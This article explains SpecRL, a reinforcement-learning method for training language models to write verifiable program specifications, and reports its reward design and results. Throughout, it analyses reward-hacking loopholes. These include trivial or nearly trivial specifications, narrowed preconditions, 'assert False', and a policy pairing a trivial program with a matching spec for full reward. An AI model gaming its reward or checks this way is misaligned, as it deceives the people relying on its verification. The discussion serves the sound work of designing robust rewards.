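One program returns the largest number in an array, or -1 if the array is empty. For `[3, 1, 4, 1, 5]`, it returns 5, and the wrong outputs are 14, 100 and 3. For the empty array, the wrong output is 99.

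A specification earns 0.05 if the system can extract it from the policy's answer, 0.15 more if it compiles and 0.30 more if the verifier proves that the program satisfies it. Only then can it earn the last 0.50, in proportion to the wrong outputs it rejects. With the four wrong outputs above, the rewards are:

| Specification | Rejects | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Compiles, but the verifier can't prove it | Not tested | 0.20 |
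| For non-empty arrays, at least as large as every element | 1 of 4 | 0.625 |
| At least as large as every element, and an element of any non-empty array | 3 of 4 | 0.875 |
| The same, and -1 for an empty array | 4 of 4 | 1.00 |

The first specification with a proof has a precondition that excludes empty arrays, and the reward penalizes this. When an input violates the precondition, the specification is true for any output, so it accepts the wrong output 99 for an empty array. A policy therefore can't raise its score by narrowing the precondition, which is one of the easiest ways to weaken a property.

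By the same arithmetic, `ensures true` would score 0.50, more than a serious attempt that the verifier can't prove. Huang and colleagues feared that the policy would end up writing such specifications, so they give 0 to trivial specifications and to answers that change the program or tell the verifier to assume something without proof.

### How well it worked

Huang and colleagues trained four sizes of Qwen2.5 and tested them on 232 longer programs from another dataset. Given eight attempts per program, the largest model (7 billion parameters) produced a specification that passed the verifier for 16.8% of the programs, up from 11.2% before reinforcement learning. The rejection rate for wrong outputs rose from 21.4% to 27.0%. The paper's headline gains of 50% and 26% are relative, and each equals 5.6 percentage points. The trained model rejected a slightly higher share of wrong outputs than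 GPT-5.1, but it still accepted nearly three-quarters of them.

Experiments on a smaller model, with 1.5 billion parameters, show why the reward needs both parts. Without the reward for rejecting wrong outputs, the single-attempt rejection rate fell from 22.2% to 19.1%. Without the reward for passing the verifier, the rate rose to 29.4%, but fewer specifications passed the verifier than before training. The policy had learned to write rules that rejected wrong outputs but couldn't be proved by the verifier. A reward for properties would have the same problem if it counted only rejections, because `assert False` rejects everything.

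Huang and colleagues also tried a reward that gives full marks to any specification provably at least as strong as an existing one, so the policy has no reason to go further even when the existing one is weak. For a program that searches a list for a name, the existing specification required only that any match the program reports be real, and it rejected two of eight wrong outputs. The policy trained with this reward added that the program must report a match in the first position, which earned full marks but rejected only five. The policy trained on wrong outputs wrote a specification that covered every position and rejected all eight.

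### Loopholes that remain

The ban on trivial specifications doesn't cover nearly trivial ones. For the largest-number program, `ensures m >= -1` is true and constrains the result `m`, but it rejects none of the four wrong outputs. Unless the filter classifies it as trivial, it receives a reward of 0.50, more than the 0.20 for an ambitious specification without a proof. Giving no reward for the proof until the specification rejects at least one wrong output would prevent this, though it would also make early training harder.

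A policy can also learn to reject only the kinds of wrong output that the language model tends to generate. The set of wrong outputs for each program is small, about 12 on average, and stays the same throughout training. Enlarging it is cheap, though, since preparing 58,256 wrong outputs for about 5,000 programs cost about $250.

A more serious limit is that SpecRL scores a specification against the program rather than the task. This is as circular as mutating a program that may itself be wrong. For the quicksort that drops duplicates, the rule that sorting keeps every element would fail verification and receive at most 0.20, while a rule that each value appears exactly once could receive the full reward. This is harmless if the aim is to document what a program does, but the reward is unsuitable for checking whether the program is correct.

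If the policy also wrote the program, it could avoid sorting by submitting a function that always returns an empty list, with the specification that the output is empty. The verifier would easily prove that the function meets this specification, and the specification would reject every other output. The pair would therefore earn the full reward, even though the specification isn't vacuous, false or weak relative to its program. A single trusted example, such as the input `[3, 1, 2]` with the expected output `[1, 2, 3]`, would expose the problem, provided that the policy can't rewrite the example.
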